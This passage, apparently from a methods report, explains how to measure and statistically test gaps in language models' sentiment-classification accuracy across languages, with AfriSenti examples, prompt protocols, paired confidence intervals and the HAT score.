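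A model could score above 81%, because it could learn what most speakers think and match the majority more often than any one person does. But the majority label from a panel of three depends partly on chance. If 60% of all Kinyarwanda speakers would call a certain tweet negative and 40% would call it neutral, the chance that a panel of three has a negative majority is $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or about 65%. A perfect model that answers "negative" to every tweet like this one would be marked wrong on about 35% of them.

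Researchers often reduce disagreement by removing the texts that cause it. *AfriSenti* leaves out tweets on which all three annotators disagreed, many sarcastic tweets in Mozambican Portuguese and Xitsonga, and offensive tweets in Algerian Arabic. There were good reasons for this, including the annotators' wellbeing, but a classifier used in Maputo or Algiers will still receive such tweets. Its test score therefore probably overstates its accuracy there, even though every test text is native.

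Some researchers now ask a language model to check translations or rate answers. This is most tempting for languages whose native speakers are hard to find, which are also the languages where models are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges and reports that researchers tend to trust the models' judgments too much and usually rely on a single model.

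### Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

A test labelled "Xitsonga" may not represent everyone who speaks it. The Xitsonga tweets in *AfriSenti* mix two variants, Changana and Ronga, which made them harder to label, and many also contain other languages of Mozambique that some annotators didn't know. People write Amharic in both the Ethiopic and the Latin alphabet, but *AfriSenti* has only Ethiopic text, so a good Amharic score doesn't show how well a model classifies messages typed in Latin letters.

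People commonly mix languages online. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, attribute some of this to technology, since many platforms offer no keyboard or spell checker for African languages and users fall back on English or French. Translated tests tend to lose this mixing. Winata and colleagues examined 100 Sundanese translations that their checkers had corrected. In 55 of them, the checker had replaced Indonesian words with Sundanese ones. They suspect that the translators used Indonesian words because Sundanese speakers often do. If so, the corrected texts contain less Indonesian than real Sundanese reviews.

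### Test items in the training data

Most test sets are public, labels included, and developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a model may have seen the answers during training. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) tested seven popular models on seven multilingual tests and found signs of such exposure for almost every model on almost every test. Copies of the tests have spread further since then.

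How leaked test items affect the accuracy gap between languages depends on which language version leaked. Suppose a model would classify 80% of new texts correctly in English and 70% in Swahili, and has memorized a random fifth of the test.

| Memorized version | English | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| English only | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| Swahili only | 80% | 76% | 4 |
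| Both | 84% | 76% | 8 |

In practice, the different language versions of a test are hard to keep separate. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained two multilingual models on translated copies of three public tests and found that leakage in one language can affect results in another. A search for the exact English wording would miss a translated copy. A leak also does more damage in a language with only one test set, because there is no other result to compare against.

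Researchers can keep test items out of the training data they control. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) removed near-copies of its test items before training an encoder on African social media posts, and Du and colleagues deleted 452 overlapping items from their training data. Neither team could do this for the data companies had originally used to train the models. The better protection is to collect some new texts after the model's release and keep them unpublished until the test is over.

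### Checking a test set

- Who wrote the texts, and in which language? If a language model translated or wrote them, the measured gap is probably too small.
- Did speakers of the language label the texts they were reading, or did the labels carry over from English?
- How often did the annotators agree, and which texts did the researchers throw away? Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 of 51 collections describe who the annotators were.
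- Are topic, length and the mix of labels similar in the languages being compared?
- Do the dialect, script, politeness and language mixing match those of the people whose messages the model will read?
- If a model checked the labels or translations, did native speakers check a sample as well?
- Were the texts public before the model's training ended?

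## Prompting the model and reading its answer

The prompt can change or reverse a model's performance gap between languages, even when the test texts stay the same. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech tests in 15 African languages, includes results for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Without solved examples in the prompt, its macro-F1 was 25.6 in Tigrinya and 18.9 in Swahili, a lead of about 7 points for Tigrinya. With 20 examples, it was 37.4 in Tigrinya and 66.3 in Swahili, a lead of about 29 points for Swahili.

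The scores from prompts without examples are probably poor evidence of how well models classify text in either language. Random guessing among three equally common labels gives a macro-F1 of about 33, so a model that scores 19 is probably giving almost every text the same label or often giving no usable label.

### Language of the instructions

For labelling, instructions in English often work slightly better than instructions in the language of the text. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which tested models on sexist comments in several Arabic dialects, English instructions beat Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, reports the same tendency. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, English instructions raised GPT-4's F1 by only a relative 1.0% for Sepedi tweets and 1.5% for Setswana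 tweets.

In some other tests, instructions in the text's own language worked better. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that, over three models and three benchmarks, English instructions made accuracy slightly lower and more variable between languages. In *Drivel-ology* (2025), which uses texts that sound like nonsense but have a hidden meaning, Mandarin instructions worked better for classification and English ones for multiple-choice questions. *The Brittle Compass* (Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Slovak instructions for classifying news about migration. Slovak instructions scored 2.1 points lower on one task and 0.5 points higher on another, but both differences could be due to chance.

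The prompt's language can still greatly affect a single model's accuracy. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among 14 emotions. On the Japanese data, Gemma 3 27B got 30.5% right with Japanese prompts, 44.1% with English ones and 39.3% with Arabic ones. Dai and colleagues highlight this case, so it is probably not typical, but an evaluator who used only Japanese prompts would have badly underestimated the model.

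Trying several prompts and keeping the best one for each language creates a different problem, because the selection itself can inflate the score. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) gave GPT-3.5 inference items in which the instruction, the text and the examples could each be in English or in the original language. Accuracy on the Swahili items was about 46% with everything in Swahili, 57% with everything in English and 73% with the best mixture, compared with 69% on the English items. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be better at Swahili than at English. The researchers picked the best of 12 mixtures using the same 250 items they scored it on, while the English items had no mixtures to choose from.

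### Label words and numbers

An evaluator can let the model write its label, or calculate how probable the model finds each label and take the highest. The second method depends on tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a model builds text. The probability of a label $y$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

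Here $x$ is the prompt. Each extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below 1, so labels with more tokens tend to score lower. Taking the $n$th root averages over the tokens and removes this penalty, but it favours labels whose later tokens are easy to guess from the first. In this invented example, a model keeps the Swahili word *hasi* ("negative") whole but splits *chanya* ("positive") into three tokens.

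| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hasi* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *chanya* | 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The text is classified as negative with the product and clearly positive with the average. If the model writes its most likely token at each step, it starts with the first piece of *chanya* and the result is also positive. The same model could therefore seem to skew negative or positive in Swahili, depending on how the evaluator reads its answer.

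In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B chose "Health" and "Sports" too often when labels were scored by the product of their token probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often when they were scored by the average. Their correction adjusts for label length and for the model's prior preference among labels. It raised macro-F1 by about 7 to 9 points over the next-best method, but it didn't help on five-class film reviews, where the labels are few and short. All their datasets are in English, so the size of the effect in other languages is unknown. Using English label words for every language at least keeps each label's token count the same across languages.

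Ordinary words are safer labels than arbitrary symbols. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that models could learn symbols from examples when there were two classes, but that meaningful words worked consistently better with three or more.

Asking for a number can change which language of instruction works best. When *What Majority Labels Hide* asked for a number from 0 to 3 instead of a label, English instructions gave the lower error in only 13 of 40 comparisons. A number's usual meaning also influences models' answers. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 English film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the scale. Between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings changed in meaning.

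### Order of the options

The order of the answer options may hardly matter for easy sentiment texts. In *Maya a1* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 changed its answer on only one of 106 three-class items when the researchers rotated the options.

The effect can be much larger in one language than in another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models four-option knowledge questions and moved the right answer from A to D. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst positions.

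| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The other languages had about a tenth as many questions as English, so chance could add a point or two to their figures, but not 20. If a sentiment prompt always lists "positive" first, a model that picks the first option too often in Chinese would seem to lean positive in Chinese. Rotating the options lets the evaluator distinguish position bias from positive bias.

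### Number, balance and order of examples

Including examples in the prompt raised macro-F1 in 35 of 40 comparisons on the Arabic comments. But on one Slovak task, Harvan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano improved from 73.1 to 86.0 when they removed the examples, while larger models barely changed. The task description mattered more, and GPT-4o mini dropped from 97.3 to 73.7 without it.

Examples can also push a model towards particular answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarize earlier research which found that models tend to choose labels that are frequent among the examples or that appear in the last ones. Each label should therefore have the same number of examples. When Wang and colleagues rearranged the same 25 examples, between 10% and 33% of labels changed, depending on the model. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 26 points when the examples came after the review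 instead of before it.

A comparison between languages should use the same prompt examples, translated into each language and kept in the same order. Otherwise one language may get more helpful examples.

### Repeated runs and reasoning

Some changes that look like effects of the prompt are random. Wang and colleagues found that running the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7 changed none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels but 16% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. For four of the ten models, they couldn't distinguish the effect of reversing the scale from this random variation. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In one comparison in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a different presentation changed 11 answers, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, while repeating the original prompt changed four.

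Piccolo and colleagues ran each prompt variant twice to separate the two kinds of variation. If $V$ prompts score $a_v$ in the first run and $b_v$ in the second, a simple version of the calculation is:

$$s_{\text{run}}^2 = \frac{1}{2V}\sum_{v}(a_v - b_v)^2, \qquad s_{\text{prompt}}^2 = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_v + b_v}{2}\right) - \frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{2}$$

Suppose four Swahili prompts, each run twice, score 70 and 72, 66 and 68, 73 and 71, and 69 and 71. The standard deviation is 1.4 points between runs and 1.9 points between prompts, so rewording the prompt affects the score a little more than chance does.

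Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, scored up to 19.9 F1 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, a separately trained model, when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The difference disappeared when the prompts included examples. When Huang and Wang switched reasoning on and off within the same model, without examples, scores on the film reviews changed by about two points at most. When the task was to classify text into 27 emotions, reasoning helped six of seven models, by up to 16 points, but it could make answers many times slower.

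Those tests were in English. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons but made some models worse at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Labelling is closer to the grammar task, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that reasoning helps. Reasoning is also hard to control. Harvan and colleagues could make only two models reason in Slovak, and only one did so consistently. Wang and colleagues found that most of their models generated hidden tokens even with reasoning switched off.

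### Translating into English first

Another method is to translate each text into English and classify the translation. The score then depends on the translator as well as the classifier, so it belongs in a separate row of the results.

Translation seems unnecessary when chatbots classify text in languages with plenty of data. *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models for multilingual sentiment analysis* (Burns and Kelsey, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several older methods on 1,000 short texts in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and on Google's English translations of them. Chatbots given the original text were the most accurate in every language except French, where an older kind of neural network was. Among the chatbots, ChatGPT was the most accurate in four languages and Claude in two.

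Translation looks more useful where a model knows the language poorly. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxic comments in 17 languages, found that Llama 3.1 8B classified English translations more accurately than the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. For encoders, translating first beat using an encoder trained on a different kind of text in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat using one trained on the same kind of text in only three of seven. The benefit for encoders grew with the amount of text available in the language and the quality of the translation. In a language with very little text, the translator may be as weak as the classifier.

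Whether translation helps also depends on the model's training. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), translation helped most models but hurt Command R+, which was trained on more languages than the others.

Translation hurts accuracy most when the answer depends on local context or tone. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of everyday cultural situations in 14 languages, accuracy was 44.5% on the original items and 36.4% on English translations. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) links 61 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on Spanish posts to slang and idioms, which Google Translate often softened. Telling the translator to preserve emotion does not reliably help. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) found that this instruction sometimes made the translation worse, and that models occasionally refused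 to translate a sensitive text under one prompt but translated it under another.

### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may refuse to answer, write a paragraph without a label, or give a number outside the scale. A provider's filter may also block the answer, as Gemini's did in the 2024 comparison. These failures can be common, and their frequency can vary with the model and the language of the instructions. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that, on one set of Arabic comments, Fanar gave numbers outside the requested range 35% of the time with Arabic instructions and 71% with English ones. In *AMEL* (2026), which asked for yes-or-no judgments, 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's answers were unusable, compared with 0.05% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

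Dropping these answers can hide a gap completely, as in this invented count of 100 texts per language.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong | 20 | 17 |
| No usable label | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy with missing answers counted as wrong | 80/100 = 80% | 68/100 = 68% |
| Accuracy with missing answers dropped | 80/100 = 80% | 68/85 = 80% |

The main score should count missing answers as wrong, because a user who needs 100 labels and gets only 85 is still missing 15. *JMed48k* (2026), a Japanese medical test, follows this rule so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. For macro-F1, a missing answer lowers the recall of the text's true class, which is the share of that class's texts that the model finds. It doesn't count against any other class.

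But under this rule, a model's score depends on both how well it understands the text and whether it follows the answer format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-sorting test, found that Mistral 7B gave no valid category for 2,771 of 38,377 documents, and that its accuracy rose about three points when the researchers dropped the unusable answers. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy with and without such answers, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does for simulated survey answers. The range of possible accuracy is also informative. If the Swahili model had labelled all 15 missing texts, its accuracy would have been between 68% and 83%.

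Some missing answers are the evaluator's fault. A program that looks only for "negative" will discard *hasi*, which is a perfectly good answer.

### A prompt protocol

This protocol is for three sentiment classes and needs 12 answers per text, or six for English texts.

1. Record the date, all settings and the exact model version, not a name such as "latest" that can point to a new version later. Set the temperature to 0 if possible, switch reasoning off and save any count of hidden tokens.
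2. Write three versions of the instruction in English, such as "Label the sentiment of this text as positive, neutral or negative. Reply with the label only." Ask a native speaker to translate them and a second one to check them, but keep the three label words in English.
3. List the labels as positive, neutral, negative in the first version; neutral, negative, positive in the second; and negative, positive, neutral in the third. Each label then appears once in each position.
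4. Give no examples in the main test. If a second test uses them, include equally many per label, translate the same ones into every language and put them before the text in a fixed order.
5. Run every version twice on the original text, each time in a new conversation, with English instructions and with translated ones. Test translated texts separately.
6. Before the first run, write down which replies count as each label, including forms in the text's language. Don't ask again after a refusal.
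7. Count missing answers as wrong. Also report their number in each language and the accuracy without them.
8. Average the three versions and both runs, keeping English and translated instructions apart. Give the lowest and highest results as well, and never choose a prompt by its score on the test texts.
9. Publish the prompts, the rules for reading replies and every raw reply.

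## Computing the gap and its uncertainty

Once an evaluator has marked every reply right or wrong, the language gap is the model's accuracy in one language minus its accuracy in another. The gap depends on how the evaluator measures accuracy, and with a few hundred texts it is partly due to chance. A gap that works well for comparing two languages can also mislead someone comparing two models.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

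Accuracy is the share of texts with the correct label. If one class is much more common than the others, a model can score well without predicting the rare ones. In this invented test, Swahili speakers labelled 80 of 100 reviews positive, and the model never answers "neutral".

| Speakers' label | Model: positive | Model: neutral | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 76 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
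| Neutral | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 0 | 16 | 100 |

The model gets 76 + 8 = 84 reviews right, so its accuracy is 84%. A program that always answered "positive" would get 80%.

Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. F1 combines it with recall, the share of a class's texts that the model finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes:

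$$P_k=\frac{c_k}{m_k},\qquad R_k=\frac{c_k}{n_k},\qquad F_k=\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k},\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of texts the model correctly puts in class $k$, $m_k$ is the total number it puts in that class, $n_k$ is the number that belong in it, and $K$ is the number of classes. The positive class has a precision of 76/84 (90%), a recall of 76/80 (95%) and an F1 of 0.93. The negative class has a precision of 8/16 (50%), a recall of 8/10 (80%) and an F1 of 0.62. The neutral class has an F1 of 0, so macro-F1 is 0.51, or 51 on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

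*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two formulas, the one above and another that averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then combines the two averages. The choice makes little difference for the Swahili reviews (51.4 or 51.9). But in one of the paper's examples, a classifier that gets 200 of 10,200 items right scores 2.0 with the formula above and 50.5 with the other. Opitz and Burst recommend the formula above.

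Macro-F1 also changes with the mix of labels, which is a problem when two native test sets have different mixes. Suppose the same model is tested on 100 texts of each class and makes the same errors on each class at the same rates as before. Its accuracy drops from 84% to 58% and its macro-F1 from 51 to 47, but its average recall stays at 58%. Opitz (2024) compared the usual measures in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that only average recall is stable in this way, and recommended also reporting the recall of each class if there are few classes.

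The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. Opitz re-examined a 2017 tweet sentiment contest that ranked systems by average recall. One of the two joint winners had a recall of 88% in one class but only 51% in another. The system with the highest accuracy among the top eight came fifth, and its recall was at least 64% in every class.

### A gap of eight points

Suppose a model labels 500 parallel items in English and Swahili.

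| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Wrong in English | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

Accuracy is 450/500 = 90% in English and 410/500 = 82% in Swahili, a gap of 8 points. The model makes 50 errors in English and 90 in Swahili, or 1.8 times as many. Someone who has to find and correct the errors by hand will probably care more about this ratio than about the gap in accuracy.

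The gap comes entirely from the 80 items with different results in the two languages: (60 − 20)/500 = 8%.

### Independent and paired intervals

A different set of 500 items would give a slightly different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. For a large test, the interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

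If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 500 texts, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{500}+\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{500}}\approx 0.0218$$

and the interval would be 8 ± 4.3 points, or 3.7 to 12.3.

But the items are the same in both languages. For such cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference for each item first. It is 1 for the 60 items that are right only in English, −1 for the 20 that are right only in Swahili and 0 for the rest. The standard error of the average difference is

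$$\sqrt{\frac{80/500-0.08^2}{500}}\approx 0.0175$$

which gives 8 ± 3.4 points, or 4.6 to 11.4.

The paired interval is narrower because some items are hard in any language. A test with unusually many sarcastic reviews lowers both accuracies, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared drop. The formula for separate texts treats the results in the two languages as independent. If they were, the model would get about 0.90 × 0.82 × 500 = 369 items right in both languages, but it got 390. An evaluator using separate texts would need about 770 per language to reach ±3.4 points.

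Miller describes the calculation for two models that answer the same questions, but it also works for one model in two languages. It requires the result for every item, so when a paper publishes only the two accuracies, readers have to use the wider interval.

The exact McNemar test uses the same 80 items to check whether there is any gap. If there were none, each item would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which compares questions in their original language with English translations, applies this test to each combination of model and language.

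When 500 items are each tested with three prompts and two runs per prompt, the evaluator should average the six answers to each item before taking the difference. If the answers barely vary, treating the 3,000 answers per language as separate items would shrink the interval to ±1.4 points without adding any information. Averages over many languages have the same problem, because the translations of one question tend to be easy or hard together. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error 1.88 times larger.

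Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation between runs, but Miller advises against doing it only for that reason, because it changes the model's behaviour. In one invented example, lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. A temperature of 0 is still the right choice if the classifier will run at 0 in practice.

The evaluator should also say whether accuracy was measured on single answers or on a majority vote over several. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes most of the gap on two benchmarks to answers varying more outside the source language, rather than being consistently different. If that holds for sentiment, majority voting could narrow the gap.

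This kind of interval doesn't account for mistakes in the test itself. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that translation errors in MGSM and inconsistent answer extraction had distorted the measured gaps. If 20 of the 60 items that the model got right only in English were mistranslated, and the model had correctly labelled the Swahili text it was given, the real gap would be 4 points, which is outside the interval.

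### The bootstrap and small test sets

Macro-F1 is not an average of item scores, so the formulas above don't apply to it. The bootstrap does, and it needs no formula for the standard error:

1. Draw 500 items at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each item's English and Swahili results together, and compute the gap in macro-F1 for this new set.
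3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the gaps.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For plain accuracy, this would give almost the same result as the paired formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. If an item has several answers, they must also stay together. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, resampled whole scenarios for this reason.

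Both methods give intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% intervals based on the standard error contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, gives 84% to 100% for the same result. For paired differences and F1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then update on the results.

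Small tests are common in low-resource languages. With the same shares of right and wrong answers, the paired formula gives ±5.4 points on the 204 test items of *SIB-200*. On the 100 items per language that Du and colleagues used, it gives ±7.7, so a single model's 8-point gap would be barely distinguishable from zero. An evaluator can work out the number of items needed in advance:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

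Here $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the item differences. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If the two languages differ on 16% of items, as in the example, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 500 items and detecting a 3-point gap about 1,400. Finding no significant gap on a 200-item test is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

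### Testing many languages at once

When no gap exists, a test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of finding one. Dror, Baumer and colleagues calculated in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) that 100 independent tests with no real differences would produce five false findings on average, with a 99.4% chance of at least one. With 13 such tests, one per language, that chance is 49%.

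The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of languages, N, and uses the result as the threshold for each language. The Holm procedure gives the same protection but misses fewer real gaps. It sorts the p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if there were no gap, from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with 0.05/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The table applies the Holm procedure to five languages. The Swahili value comes from the McNemar test above, and the others are invented.

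| Language | p-value | Holm threshold | Gap established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Yoruba | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Hausa | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No, stop here |
| Igbo | 0.030 | – | No |
| Zulu | 0.200 | – | No |

Without a correction, four languages would have a significant gap. The Holm correction leaves two, and Bonferroni leaves one. When Dror and colleagues applied Holm to a published comparison of two grammar-tagging programs in 23 languages, the number of significant differences fell from 11 to 6. Holm is also valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do when every language has translations of the same items.

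The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, and it would keep all four languages in the table. That may be acceptable for choosing which languages to investigate further, but not for telling Igbo speakers that a product works worse for them.

Comparing several models adds more tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that does these calculations. According to the paper that introduces it, most evaluations still report a score with no error bar.

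### Absolute and relative gaps

The same 8 points can describe very different situations.

| English accuracy | Other language | Gap | Share of English accuracy | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 8 points | 80% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points | 91% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 91% | 8 points | 92% | 9.0 |

The last model has the smallest gap between the languages when the other language's accuracy is measured as a share of English accuracy, but by far the largest when the gap is measured by errors. Both measures are valid, so it is safest to publish the accuracy in each language and let readers calculate what they need.

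Some researchers define the gap as the score in the best language minus the score in the worst, as *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) does, instead of English minus another language. This gap tends to grow with the number of languages, even if the model is equally good at all of them. If a model's true accuracy were 82% in each of ten languages, and each language were tested on a separate set of 500 texts, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points.

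Other measures summarize the spread over all languages in one number, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, object that with such measures a model that is equally bad in every language looks as fair as one that is equally good. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, divide each score by the score expected of a typical model on that task in that language. They adjust for task difficulty because languages appear in different tests. For example, Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by raw average score only because it appeared in a single, fairly easy test, and it ranked 34th after the adjustment.

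### Comparing models by their gaps

Difficulty also affects the gap within a single test. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses puzzles of adjustable complexity, models scored nearly 100% in every language on the simplest versions, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity. The gap will therefore be small if the whole test is easy for a model. It will also be small if the model fails almost everything, because low English accuracy leaves little room for other languages to score lower.

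*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined this problem with 20 models and three benchmarks. A straight-line fit to English accuracy (or, on one benchmark, accuracy in the language of the original source) explained more than 94% of the variation between models in average accuracy in the other languages. A better score in Swahili may therefore mean only that the model has improved in general. The raw gap doesn't solve this problem. On multiple-choice questions in 29 languages, Gemma 3's gap grew from 2.7 points in the 1-billion-weight version to 6.4 in the 27-billion one, which looks like a step backwards.

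Their alternative, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, compares models as if they found the English questions equally hard. The researchers put each question to the model ten times per language. Let $s$ be the share of right answers in English and $t$ the average share in the other languages. Let $f(s)$ be the average $t$ among questions with a given $s$, and $p(s)$ the distribution of questions over the values of $s$. Then

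$$\text{accuracy in other languages}=\int_0^1 f(s)\,p(s)\,ds,\qquad \text{gap}=\int_0^1 \bigl(s-f(s)\bigr)\,p(s)\,ds$$

The curve $f$ describes how well ability carries over from English, and $p$ describes how good the model is in English. Both of the usual measures depend on both $f$ and $p$. If $f(s)=0.8s$, for example, the gap is a fifth of English accuracy, so it is 4 points for a model that scores 20% in English and 12 points for one that scores 60%, even though ability transfers equally well in both models.

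HAT removes $p$ by giving every value of $s$ equal weight:

$$\text{HAT}=2\int_0^1 f(s)\,ds$$

The 2 makes perfect transfer, $f(s)=s$, come out as 1. To estimate $f$, Bajpai and colleagues fit a straight line through zero, $f(s)=ms$. The integral is then $m/2$, so HAT is simply the slope $m$, and the least-squares formula for it is

$$m=\frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose three questions have shares of 1, 0.5 and 0 in English and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 in the other languages. The sums are 1.0 and 1.25, so HAT is 0.8, or 80 on a 100-point scale. The third question adds nothing to either sum because the model never gets it right in English.

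On the multiple-choice questions, HAT rose from 58.4 for the small Gemma 3 model to 77.2 for the large one, and the 95% intervals are far apart. The simple ratio of accuracy in the other languages to accuracy in English rose only from 84% to 86%. Guessing is a likely reason the two measures differ. The questions have up to ten options, and the small model got only about 17% right in English, so many of its right answers in any language must have been lucky. HAT leaves out the lucky answers to questions that the model never gets right in English.

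The raw gap can mislead in either direction. On maths problems, it shrank from 24.7 points to 4.1 between the same two models, while HAT rose from 47.7 to 95.3. The large model scored close to 100% in English, which left little room for a gap.

HAT requires ten runs per question, its intervals are wider than those of a simpler transfer score, and leaked test items can inflate it. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate of $s$, which tends to lower the slope and could penalize weak models. This may be a minor problem, because the score of a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 67 whether the researchers used 5, 10 or 20 runs.

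The three benchmarks test factual recall, maths and academic knowledge, not sentiment, and the line through zero fits sentiment less well. A model that always labelled English correctly and guessed among three labels in Swahili would get a HAT of about 33, even though no ability had transferred from English. An evaluator could correct for this by first subtracting the chance level from both accuracies, but nobody seems to have tested HAT on sentiment labels. HAT isn't needed to compare Swahili with Hausa in a single model, because English accuracy is the same in both comparisons, and Bajpai and colleagues consider the traditional measures useful there.

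## The gaps found, by model, language and task

Recent models lose almost no accuracy outside English when they sort texts by topic, but they lose a lot when they judge what a text implies or whether it is toxic. The evidence on sentiment is patchier. Leading chatbots label French and Japanese reviews about equally well, but GPT-4o and even GPT-5 still mislabel many tweets in African languages. Most of the African sentiment tests contain no English tweets, so they don't measure how large the gap with English is.

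The drop in accuracy outside English predates today's chatbots. Du and colleagues cite XTREME, a multilingual test collection from 2020, and MEGA, a 2023 collection for generative models. On both, accuracy fell most sharply in languages with fewer resources. The models tested are long outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Sentiment in 14 African languages

The most detailed sentiment results use the *AfriSenti* tweets. Belay and colleagues compared 11 prompted models with their own encoder, AfroXLMR-Social. They had pretrained it further on 3.56 million sentences of African tweets and news, then fine-tuned it on labelled tweets. They copied the prompted models' scores from the AfroBench leaderboard. Each score is the best from five prompts, none of which included solved examples.

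| Language | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | AfroXLMR-Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
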